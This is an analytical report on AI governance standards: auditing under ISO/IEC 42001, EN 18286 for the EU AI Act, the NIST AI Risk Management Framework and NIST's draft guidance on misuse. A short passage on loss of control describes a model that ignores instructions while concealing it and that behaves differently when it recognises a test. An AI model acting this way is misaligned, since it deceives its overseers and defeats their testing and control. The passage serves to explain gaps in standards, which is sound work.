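
European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, and Slovenia's standards body sells it as EN ISO/IEC 42001 (SIST, 2026). It remains separate from EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote to address the AI Act's legal requirements.

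### An audit of "appropriate" testing

A company that develops a large language model might promise "appropriate" testing before each release and then apply for a certificate. The auditor would first check the scope, because the promise falls outside the audit if the management system covers only the company's customer-service chatbot. If the scope includes the model, the auditor would then look in the statement of applicability for the Annex A control on verification and validation. The company could exclude that control only with a reason, and it is hard to think of a good one for a model developer.

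The control requires the company to define its testing measures and the criteria for using them. Under the company's plan, staff try 500 prompts that ask for forbidden material, such as working malware, and managers approve the release if the model complies with fewer than 5% of them. The auditor can check that the plan covers the risks in the company's own assessment, that the testers are qualified, and that someone with authority approved the threshold.

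Next the auditor samples some releases. In March the model complied with 4% of the prompts, and the records are in order. In June it complied with 7%, and the company released it anyway without recording an exception. The auditor reports a nonconformity, and the company has to find and correct the cause. The company would probably not lose its certificate over one lapse, but it could if it didn't fix the problem.

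The audit would not settle whether 5% was low enough. A model could meet the company's criterion after complying with 24 requests for malware. The auditor could object if the company had given no reasoning for its limit, but could not impose a stricter one, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain a limit. The auditor would not normally run the prompts or check whether a skilled attacker would succeed with better ones. If the company had raised its limit to 10% in May, with a written justification and the required signature, the June release would have conformed.

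"Appropriate" thus comes to mean what the company decided and wrote down. Customers gain something from this, since the company can no longer skip its tests quietly. But the gain is limited because verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification", according to a note to the entry on verification in ISO/IEC 22989.

### Who holds a certificate, and who grants it

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had achieved accredited certification for its AI management system, meaning that an accreditation body had approved the certifier to do this work. The certifier was Schellman Compliance, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows that the certification has appeared in a public registry since October 2025. Anthropic calls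 the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is fair, provided readers understand that Schellman validated the framework and did not certify that Anthropic's models are safe.

Other companies that develop AI also have certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for a few named services, including Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. Buyers should first read the scope stated on a certificate, because a company may have certified one commercial service and left out the team that trains its next model. Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system", which sounds broad, but the wording on the certificate determines what is covered.

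Certifiers have had their own AI standard since July 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and should ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or use AI, according to ISO/IEC (2025). In its description of the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), BSI says the standard sets specific competence criteria for staff because this certification market is new. For example, an auditor experienced in factory quality might not think to check whether a developer's test questions had leaked into its training data.

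Anthropic's certificate was issued six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so its certifier presumably worked from the general rules and whatever its accreditation body added. Better auditors should ask more probing questions about how a developer reached its thresholds, but they will still be auditing a management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 gives them no thresholds to apply.

### Process and outcome

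Critics of management system standards complain that certification covers a company's processes, while the public wants to know about outcomes. A company with careful records and weak tests can hold the same certificate as one with strong tests. Tamponi and colleagues make a related argument about robustness standards under the AI Act, warning that general directions leave so much to interpretation that they could cause "superficial compliance". They were not writing about ISO/IEC 42001, but their argument applies to it at least as well, because it is more general than any robustness standard. A developer under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to choose an interpretation that it already meets.

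Defenders of certification can reply that auditors can check process evidence today but mostly cannot check product thresholds. An auditor can read a risk assessment, ask who approved a release and find out whether engineers ran the tests they planned, but there is no agreed score at which a general-purpose model becomes safe enough. The comparison of the two medical classifiers also supports their argument, because a threshold for one would have been useless for the other. After an accident, investigators can also use the records to compare what the developer expected with what happened.

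This explains well why SC 42 started with processes, but it gives a court or a customer no reason to treat a certificate as evidence that a model is safe. It is also less convincing for narrow systems such as the recruitment tool, where a standard could cap the difference in error rates between age groups if the committee agreed on a limit.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards at the top and adding field-specific standards beneath them, along with a repository of recommended tests that European standards bodies would maintain. Developers could suggest new methods for the repository without waiting for a formal revision. An auditor could then at least ask why a hospital supplier had ignored the recommended tests for medical images. The weakness is that developers would be proposing some of the methods auditors later use to judge them, so the standards bodies would need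 enough expertise of their own to reject tests that are too easy to pass.

### Functional safety and test methods

SC 42's work on functional safety deals more directly with the product. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory robot when someone steps too near. The technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers AI that forms part of the protective system, as when a camera has to recognise a person; conventional equipment that protects people from a machine controlled by AI; and the use of AI to design the protective system. Conventional protection is probably the easiest to assess, because a mechanical stop limits the robot's arm whatever the neural network does.

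As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements, but SC 42 is developing it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, in May 2024. This part will matter most to auditors, since it should give them clauses that a manufacturer can fail to meet. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three arrangements, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

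The committee's work on testing is further along, though uneven. It has a technical specification for measuring the accuracy of classifiers, and the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits, usually under restrictive assumptions. The draft of Part 3 covers statistical tests, which it says can search widely for failures and produce examples but cannot guarantee that none remain. The draft also advises against using some of its methods to judge a single model in isolation, because they are suitable only for comparing models.

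These methods suit systems whose answers are either right or wrong. In the draft, adversarial robustness means keeping outputs correct when someone has slightly altered an input to cause a mistake. But a person may use a long, ordinary-looking story to trick a language model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the explanation may be accurate. A test of accuracy would count that answer as a success unless the developer had specified refusal as the expected behaviour.

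### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

SC 42 appears to have published no document devoted to catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or to the loss of human control over a highly capable system. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 has seven headings for sources of risk, including the complexity of the environment and hardware problems. Neither danger is among them, and the closest heading is "Level of automation". A developer can include biological weapons in its own risk assessment, but an outsider cannot tell from a certificate whether it did.

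TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The causes it lists include interrupted communication, limited resources and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. This definition fits a drone that has lost its radio link well. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually mean a different failure, in which a model receives an instruction and can follow it but does something else, perhaps while hiding this. Such a model would arguably fail the specification's condition that a system can show its state to its controller, but testers would have to detect the concealment before they could record the failure. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its obeying a stop command during testing is poor evidence that it would obey one in use.

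## EN 18286: the first European standard cited under the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286:2026 to turn that duty into clauses an auditor can check. The Act gives these providers less freedom than ISO/IEC 42001, under which a certified company chooses its own objectives and most of its own controls.

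Standards bodies sell the finished text, so the public can read only abstracts, commentary and part of a draft for free. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the contents list, the definitions and the opening requirements of the October 2025 draft, ending partway through clause 4.4.3. The committee later changed the document. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for the British standards body BSI, refers to clauses 8.8 and 9.7, which the October draft did not contain.

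### From the statute to the clauses

Article 17 lists thirteen elements of the quality management system. The first is a strategy for complying with the Act, which must cover conformity assessment and later changes to the AI system. Others cover how the provider designs and develops the AI system, when it tests it, which technical standards it applies and how it manages data. Another is the risk management required by Article 9. Once the AI system is in use, the provider needs procedures for monitoring it, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities and customers. The remaining elements are record-keeping, resources and a framework that makes managers and other staff accountable.

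The provider must put all of this into written policies, procedures and instructions. Small firms may do it more simply, provided they keep the level of protection the Act requires. The article doesn't specify what makes a strategy good or a test procedure adequate, and a two-page strategy in which the provider promises to obey the law would arguably satisfy its wording.

The draft standard has ten clauses. The first three give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 cover the organisation, including management's responsibilities, planning, staff competence and periodic review. Clauses 8 and 9 follow each AI system from inception to retirement, and Naderi and colleagues compare them to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The provider defines which AI systems its quality management system covers. A company that sells a recruitment tool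 and an exam-marking tool could use one test procedure for both but would need separate test results for each.

The final standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, according to its abstract in the catalogue of Estonia's standards body (EVS, 2026). The scope clause of the October draft had no such sentence. The committee had good reason to add it, because the standard's definition of quality makes little sense for anyone else.

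### Quality as compliance

In ordinary quality management, a product has quality to the degree that it meets requirements, including what its customers expect. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note adds that this includes the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 adapted the ISO definition by deleting the words "degree of" and inserting "regulatory". Under the draft's definition, a recruitment tool that fills vacancies in a day might please an employer, but it would lack quality if it unlawfully disadvantaged applicants over fifty.

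The committee also narrowed the word "requirement". ISO's definition includes needs that are "generally implied", while the draft keeps only those that are "stated and obligatory". The narrower definition helps auditors by letting them work from a finite list of legal duties, but it excludes precautions that no law requires, even ones most engineers would think sensible.

The definition is weak because it refers back to the Act. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so under the definition a good-quality system has appropriate accuracy, and the provider still does not know what "appropriate" means. The standard requires the provider to identify the duty, decide how to meet it and keep evidence.

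Quality in this sense means almost nothing for a company with few duties under the Act. Naderi and colleagues checked which clauses a provider of lower-risk systems could use. They found about 47% fully assessable and another 37% usable with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including those on compliance strategy and post-market monitoring, had no substance left for such a provider. A developer of large language models would face the same problem. The draft copies the Act's definition of "provider", which includes developers of general-purpose AI models, but Article 17 applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

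### Annex ZA and the Commission's citation

Annex ZA is EN 18286's version of Annex Z, the table that maps a standard's clauses to the law. The draft labels it informative, so it adds no requirements, but the foreword describes it as an integral part of the document. It matters more to a lawyer than most of the normative text because it shows the limits of the presumption of conformity. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's briefing, ties the presumption to the standard's "shall" clauses, so following notes and recommendations does not provide it.

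In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) call this kind of mapping a "contract with the presumption of conformity" and want it to be traceable clause by clause. If the annex linked all of clause 9 to Article 17 in a single row, and a provider reported every incident properly but neglected its suppliers, neither the provider nor a court could tell which part of the presumption had been lost. If each duty had its own row, the failure would affect only the row on suppliers.

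Like Article 40, the annex's title in the draft does not cover Article 17. It refers to the Act's "essential requirements", which the draft's definitions place in Chapter III, Section 2. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* nevertheless presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity, "especially" with Article 17.

The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists under the title "on the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems". The Commission can restrict a citation, withholding the presumption of conformity from particular clauses or for particular requirements. Only the Decision itself shows whether the Commission restricted the citation of EN 18286, so a provider should read it with Annex ZA before claiming the presumption for any clause.

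### Two duties in the words of the standard

Article 17 requires "a strategy for regulatory compliance". Under the draft, the provider first determines which legal requirements its AI systems must meet at any point in their life cycle, and reviews that list systematically. The strategy must cover at least the quality management system itself, the essential requirements, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and data management. The provider must keep the strategy as documented information.

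The draft then lists seven essential requirements, from risk management to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each that applies, the provider selects one or more of four approaches: a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a common specification, another standard, or some other technical solution. The draft's example of the last is a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment of that use.

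For the recruitment tool, the result might be a table with seven rows. The provider cannot yet enter a cited standard in the row for accuracy, because the Commission has cited none on that subject. It might instead enter SC 42's technical specification on measuring classifiers, together with its own method for comparing error rates by age group. An auditor can report a blank row as a nonconformity and can also challenge a weak entry, since the clause allows only approaches that "provide compliance" with the requirement. An auditor who thought the company's error limit too generous could do little about it under ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 lets the auditor judge that limit against the legal requirement, although for accuracy the requirement is still only an "appropriate" level.

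The Act also requires the strategy to cover modifications. The draft has a separate clause on changes to AI systems and repeats, with small edits, the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the provider planned to retrain its tool every quarter on new CVs and included that plan in the first assessment, the retraining would probably not count. Extending the tool from hiring to decisions about dismissal would count, because its purpose would change.

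Post-market monitoring is harder to follow in public documents because the draft covers it in clause 9.4, which is not in the free sample. Article 17 refers to Article 72, which requires a provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still complies. The draft makes this one of the five subjects of the compliance strategy. The definitions give some idea of the committee's intentions. JTC 21 took ISO's definition of monitoring and added "repeatedly" and "using inputs including measurements", so a single check at launch or an occasional conversation with customers would not be enough. A "complaint" can be a claim that the system breaks the law or has caused harm, and the definition does not limit complaints to paying customers.

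The provider of the recruitment tool might therefore collect shortlists from employers, measure errors by age group every month and compare the results with its pre-launch tests. If the gap in error rates between older and younger applicants grew from one percentage point to four, the provider would have to analyse the change. It might also have to report the change, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, repeated in the draft, includes breaches of duties intended to protect fundamental rights.

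Bisconti and Galisai recommend that standards require providers to define in a monitoring plan how large a change should start an investigation, but they argue that a standard for all sectors cannot supply the numbers. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that sector standards set the limits, using the general standard's methods. EN 18286 applies to every sector, so by their argument the thresholds would have to come from a sector standard, and until one exists the provider has to choose them.

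### Why JTC 21 did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to address Article 17. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office considered ISO/IEC 42001 only partly in line with the Act as adopted. ISO/IEC 42001 was later adopted as a European standard, but this did not give it a role in the presumption of conformity.

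EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in whose interests the management system serves. ISO/IEC 42001 serves the organisation's own objectives. Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider also sets its own "quality objectives", but each must be measurable and help ensure that the provider consistently meets its legal requirements. The draft follows the Act's definition of risk, and harm means injury to people's health, interference with their rights, or damage to property or the environment. If a provider is sued for discrimination, the discrimination counts as harm under this definition, but the provider's financial loss from the lawsuit does not.

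ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out controls if it gives reasons. Smith explains that a standard for the AI Act may not allow the provider to make such arbitrary choices. For example, an organisation that considers incident reporting unnecessary can leave it out and explain why in its statement of applicability, but providers of high-risk systems have a statutory duty to report incidents.

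Naderi and colleagues compared the two standards against Article 17. Their findings, with clause numbers for EN 18286 from the draft, were roughly these:

| Duty in Article 17 | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | Clause 4.4 | No counterpart |
| Design and testing of each system | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 | General process requirements, with controls the organisation selects |
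| Data management | Clause 8.5 | Controls the organisation selects |
| Post-market monitoring | Clause 9.4 | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Clause 9.5 | No counterpart |
| Communication with authorities | Clause 7.3 | No counterpart |

The comparison slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since its Annex A contains a control on telling users about incidents. But that control does not require notifying a market surveillance authority by a statutory deadline, as the Act does.

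Companies that already hold the international certificate may reasonably complain about running two systems, but the overlap between the standards should reduce the extra work. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, documents, staff and internal review, and Annex D of the draft matches the two standards clause by clause. A certified company would mostly have to add work on individual products. BSI sells certification and training for both standards, so it has a reason to present EN 18286 as a manageable addition to the international standard, but the draft's contents list supports the comparison.

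The draft departs less from ISO/IEC 42001 on consultation with the people an AI system affects. It suggests that a provider checking its controls on risks to fundamental rights can consult those people or civil society groups, bring in independent experts or test the system in real conditions. These suggestions are in a note to a definition, and the annex on consultation is informative, which means it sets no requirements. The maker of a recruitment tool could apparently conform without consulting any job applicants, unless a clause outside the free sample requires it.

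### What the provider still has to show

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as addressing "measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality, and cybersecurity". A provider that follows the standard has shown that it has a system for dealing with these subjects, but not that its training data were representative, that a recruiter can override the tool's ranking, or that the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on these matters, but EN 18286 lists no normative references, so conforming to it does not require following them.

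A non-compliant product is evidence against a quality management system that "ensures compliance", but it does not prove that the system is defective. The standard has a clause on nonconformities because some are expected, and a provider that finds a fault and removes its cause is using the system as intended.

The rules on conformity assessment treat the two questions separately. Most providers of high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III may assess their own compliance, in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the product meets the essential requirements, and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. EN 18286 directly supports the first step. The provider of the recruitment tool has to defend its error rates in the second.

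A certificate is optional throughout that procedure because the presumption of conformity comes from following the cited standard. According to one BSI slide, any provider or deployer of a high-risk system "will be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". That is wrong for most recruitment software, and a small provider relying on the slide could pay for an audit the Act does not require.

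## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American document on managing AI risk. It covers much the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001, but no national bodies voted on it and no auditor can issue an official certificate for it. Congress asked for a voluntary framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023, almost a year before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Colorado's abandoned defence named this framework, and the Texas defence names a companion document.

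### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Each function has categories, which are broad outcomes, and subcategories, which are narrower ones.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff | 6 | 19 |
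| Map | Establishes what the system is for and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats risks, responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

The framework divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The developer of a hospital triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, might start with "govern" by making a named executive responsible for its release. Under "map", the team would write down who will use the tool and what could go wrong, such as a tired nurse trusting the ranking over a patient's obvious distress. Under "measure", it would compare the tool's rankings with doctors' judgements on past cases. Under "manage", the executive would decide whether to release the tool, and the team would plan how a hospital can switch it off if it goes wrong.

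NIST does not require organisations to follow this order or pursue all 72 outcomes. They may choose the ones that suit their resources, and NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

Much of the "measure" function consists of checking a system for seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias controlled. NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for the rest, since a tool that ranks patients wrongly is useless even if it protects their privacy. The characteristics can conflict. For example, a hospital might have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose rankings a doctor can understand. NIST leaves such choices to human judgement, as it does the choice of metrics and their "precise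 threshold values". It also does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

The companion Playbook, an online resource, suggests practical actions for achieving the outcomes. It is also voluntary, and users can take what they need from it for their own internal guidance. NIST planned to review comments on the Playbook twice a year and expects to formally review the framework by 2028.

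### A safety outcome as a pass-or-fail test

Under subcategory 2.6 of the "measure" function, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks identified under "map". Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. The organisation's safety metrics cover reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails.

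An assessor could fail the triage developer on parts of this. If the company has no record of a safety evaluation since launch, it has not evaluated the tool regularly. The assessor could also give a tool built for adults a newborn's records and see whether it hands the case to a nurse or still produces a confident ranking.

The central phrases are much harder to test. If the tool marks two in every thousand heart attacks as non-urgent, a developer with a tolerance of three per thousand has met the criterion, while a competitor with an identical tool and a tolerance of one has not. The evaluation also covers only risks the developer identified earlier, so a developer that never considered the tired nurse has nothing to test on that point. Another subcategory calls for ways to track unanticipated risks, which may help after launch.

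The wording isn't binding either. NIST writes that the system "is evaluated", which describes good practice, whereas an ISO committee would write that the organisation "shall" evaluate it. A company can skip 2.6 and still truthfully say that it uses the framework. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would at least have to record why it had left out a control. One of NIST's outcomes is that organisations document the risks they will not measure, but a company may skip that one too.

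A buyer such as the hospital could fix most of these defects by contract. It could require the outcome in 2.6, set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks as the pass mark, list the kinds of patient the test must include, and choose the assessor. The framework would then serve as a sensible outline for the test.

### Where NIST got its definition of "safe"

NIST took its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. Under this definition, a safe system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an older standard on the life cycle of software, defines safety in nearly the same terms. The best-known American guidance on AI therefore uses a definition from general software engineering, and a Texas judge interpreting "safe" in a NIST document may consult an ISO vocabulary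 to do so.

Borrowing the definition lets a company that sells in several countries use the same one in all its paperwork. But NIST also inherited a gap in the original, which leaves someone else to specify the "defined conditions". A developer can make its system look safer by defining them narrowly. If the conditions for a language model include only honest users, the fact that it will explain how to make a nerve agent does not count against it. The definition also omits unfair treatment, so the recruitment tool that rejects too many older applicants would have a fairness problem, which NIST lists separately, but not a safety problem.

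For robustness, NIST again used TS 5723, which defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". That is better wording than the "under any circumstances" in SC 42's vocabulary, but a developer and an auditor who both rely on ISO/IEC definitions could now disagree about what robustness means. In a small slip, NIST also says its definitions of reliability and validation come from "the same standard", but it credits the first to TS 5723 and the second to ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management.

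### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the general framework to a particular setting, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work on the differences. Other profiles, such as the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, cover a technology that many sectors use. According to NIST's *Generative AI*, the agency wrote the profile to carry out a task in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

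The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several concern what a model might produce:

- information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that the model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual deepfakes of real people
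- harmful bias
- damage to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

The others are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, environmental impacts, problems in how people and AI work together (such as excessive trust) and risks from components that other companies supply.

NIST suggests actions for each risk and links them to the framework's subcategories. The public draft contained more than 400 actions, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The final version has just over 200, although *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (August 2024), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still gave the higher figure.

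Subcategory 2.6 shows how much a profile can narrow the general text. The framework calls for an evaluation of safety risks. The profile suggests checking training data for information about weapons, verifying that the system properly handles requests that could lead to cyberattacks or weapons creation, and regularly testing whether users can get around its safety measures. A developer can plan its work from that list, and an assessor can ask which of the checks the developer ran. But the profile doesn't specify how many successful attacks would be too many, or whether a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests handles them "properly".

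### How NIST writes and revises a text

NIST usually begins with a request for information, a public list of questions that anyone may answer. It then holds workshops, releases one or more drafts for public comment and decides what to change. For the framework, it issued a concept paper and two drafts and held three large workshops. The process took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on NIST's AI resource site.

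NIST still works this way. Its March 2026 slide presentation reported about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents (NIST, 2026). A workshop on AI incidents in May drew more than 400 participants, and NIST published the findings in November as a basis for later guidance (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). In August it released a draft method for designing evaluations of AI systems and invited public comments until 6 October (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

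NIST calls the framework a "consensus resource", but NIST did not need consensus in ISO's sense. A national body in SC 42 can vote against a draft, while a company or campaign group that dislikes a NIST draft can only try to persuade the staff, who can reject a change even if every commenter wants it. Outsiders can, however, comment directly without joining a national delegation. NIST also publishes the comments, so researchers can compare the changes companies requested with the final text.

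NIST has also begun drafting text for standards organisations that adopt documents by vote. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, the agency collects comments on an early text and then works with interested parties to submit it to these organisations. By March 2026 it had released outlines for two such texts, one on testing and evaluation and one on documenting datasets and models. If a committee uses them, American companies could meet NIST's wording again as an international standard.

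### What developers use the framework for

Large AI developers cite the framework mostly to organise their reports on responsible AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the company's work on generative AI under NIST's headings of govern, map, measure and manage. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) uses the same four headings. Google also announced that an outside evaluator had rated its cloud AI business "mature" in an assessment based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework contains no maturity scale, so a customer would need to know how the evaluator defined "mature".

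OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which govern dangerous capabilities, tie safeguards to the companies' own judgements about what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice build a weapon. Neither company could determine from NIST's four functions when to withhold a model. California's disclosure duty under SB 53 gives large developers another reason to mention NIST's framework.

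There is little public evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer. In 2023 NIST promised to work with outside partners to develop ways of measuring its effectiveness. The framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, covers adoption only by directing readers to a collection of examples from organisations that use it. These examples show that companies find the vocabulary convenient, but not how those companies would have behaved without it, and an organisation with a bad experience has little reason to submit one.

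### The order to revise it

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appeared in the plan's section on protecting free speech and American values.

Taken literally, the order would change little. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, though one covers assessing the environmental impact of training and managing models. One of the six "govern" categories gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and two subcategories specify demographically diverse teams. NIST could delete those phrases without changing any safety tests.

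The order does not specify whether a test for bias counts as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. On a broader reading, it would. NIST could then remove the subcategory on evaluating fairness, and with it its support for comparing the recruitment tool's error rates by age. The Generative AI Profile is more exposed to such changes than the framework, because its twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The order names only the framework, but a change to the profile would also change the Texas defence, which depends on the profile's most recent version.

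NIST appears not to have published a revised framework by the end of 2026, more than sixteen months after the order. In March it listed the revision among its future work, and its *Executive Summary*, the online version of the framework's introduction, says that a new version is in progress. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current text. The framework's main page has changed with less notice. The January 2025 copy in NIST (2025) recommended a State Department profile on AI and human rights, which the later page does not mention.

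In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the profile would help operators turn the seven characteristics into requirements for their suppliers, including predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. It would also reconcile definitions that differ between AI and industrial engineering. This could make "safe" much more precise for a water utility, but so far NIST has only described the profile and invited contributions.

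An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). NIST renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework under its old title. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which describes a draft profile of the agency's separate Cybersecurity Framework, now refers to "Generative SI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but on a NIST page the term can also mean an ordinary chatbot.

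An elected government has a reasonable claim to change a text like this. Whether a risk team should be demographically diverse is a value judgement, and NIST wrote that trade-offs between the characteristics depend on "the values at play". Voters can remove an administration whose choices they dislike, but they can't remove the members of SC 42. The White House also published its one-sentence instruction, which anyone can compare with the eventual result.

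The order decided part of the outcome before NIST asked anyone for comments. An engineer who can show that testing for bias catches real faults may persuade NIST's staff, but they cannot overrule the White House. A later president could restore the deleted passages just as quickly, and a company with a ten-year product might have to follow several definitions of good practice.

The 2020 Act limits how far an administration can change the text. It tells NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, robustness, fairness and bias. An administration can rewrite those definitions but would need Congress to remove the subjects. President Trump rescinded the order behind the profile on 20 January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, but the profile stayed in use after the change of government.

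NIST's safety terms are probably fairly secure against revision, since they come from engineering documents that neither party has much reason to dispute, but "fair" is much less secure. Anyone drafting a contract can avoid the problem by citing "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023", whose wording will stay the same whatever NIST publishes next, but a company relying on the Texas defence does not have that option.

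## NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary guidelines on the misuse of very capable models. NIST's risk framework does not help developers decide when to withhold a dangerous model, but these guidelines come closer to addressing that question. Of all the documents from the three bodies, they most resemble the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic write for themselves. The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but NIST appears never to have finished the guidelines.

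The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks meets the definition even if safeguards make it refuse them.

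The guidelines are narrower than the definition because they cover only deliberate misuse. A model that escaped its developer's control without anyone misusing it could meet the definition, but the institute explicitly left out accidental harms. It also left out smaller, specialised models, though it acknowledged that people can misuse those too.

### Seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives and twenty practices for reaching them. Each practice comes with recommendations and with examples of records that could show how a company carried it out. The main audience is the companies that train the models, since they know the most about the models and control their initial release. A company may meet the objectives in any way it considers "appropriate and proportionate". If it replaces a suggested practice with its own, it can document why its own works at least as well.

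Suppose a company plans a model that will be good at finding flaws in software. Under the draft, its first objective is to identify the risk of misuse. Before training, staff forecast the model's abilities from "proxy models", similar models already in use, and then write threat profiles. One profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks, the steps of the attack, where the model would help and the harm to patients. A hostile government with the same aim would need a separate profile. The company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and records why it thinks the profiles cover enough.

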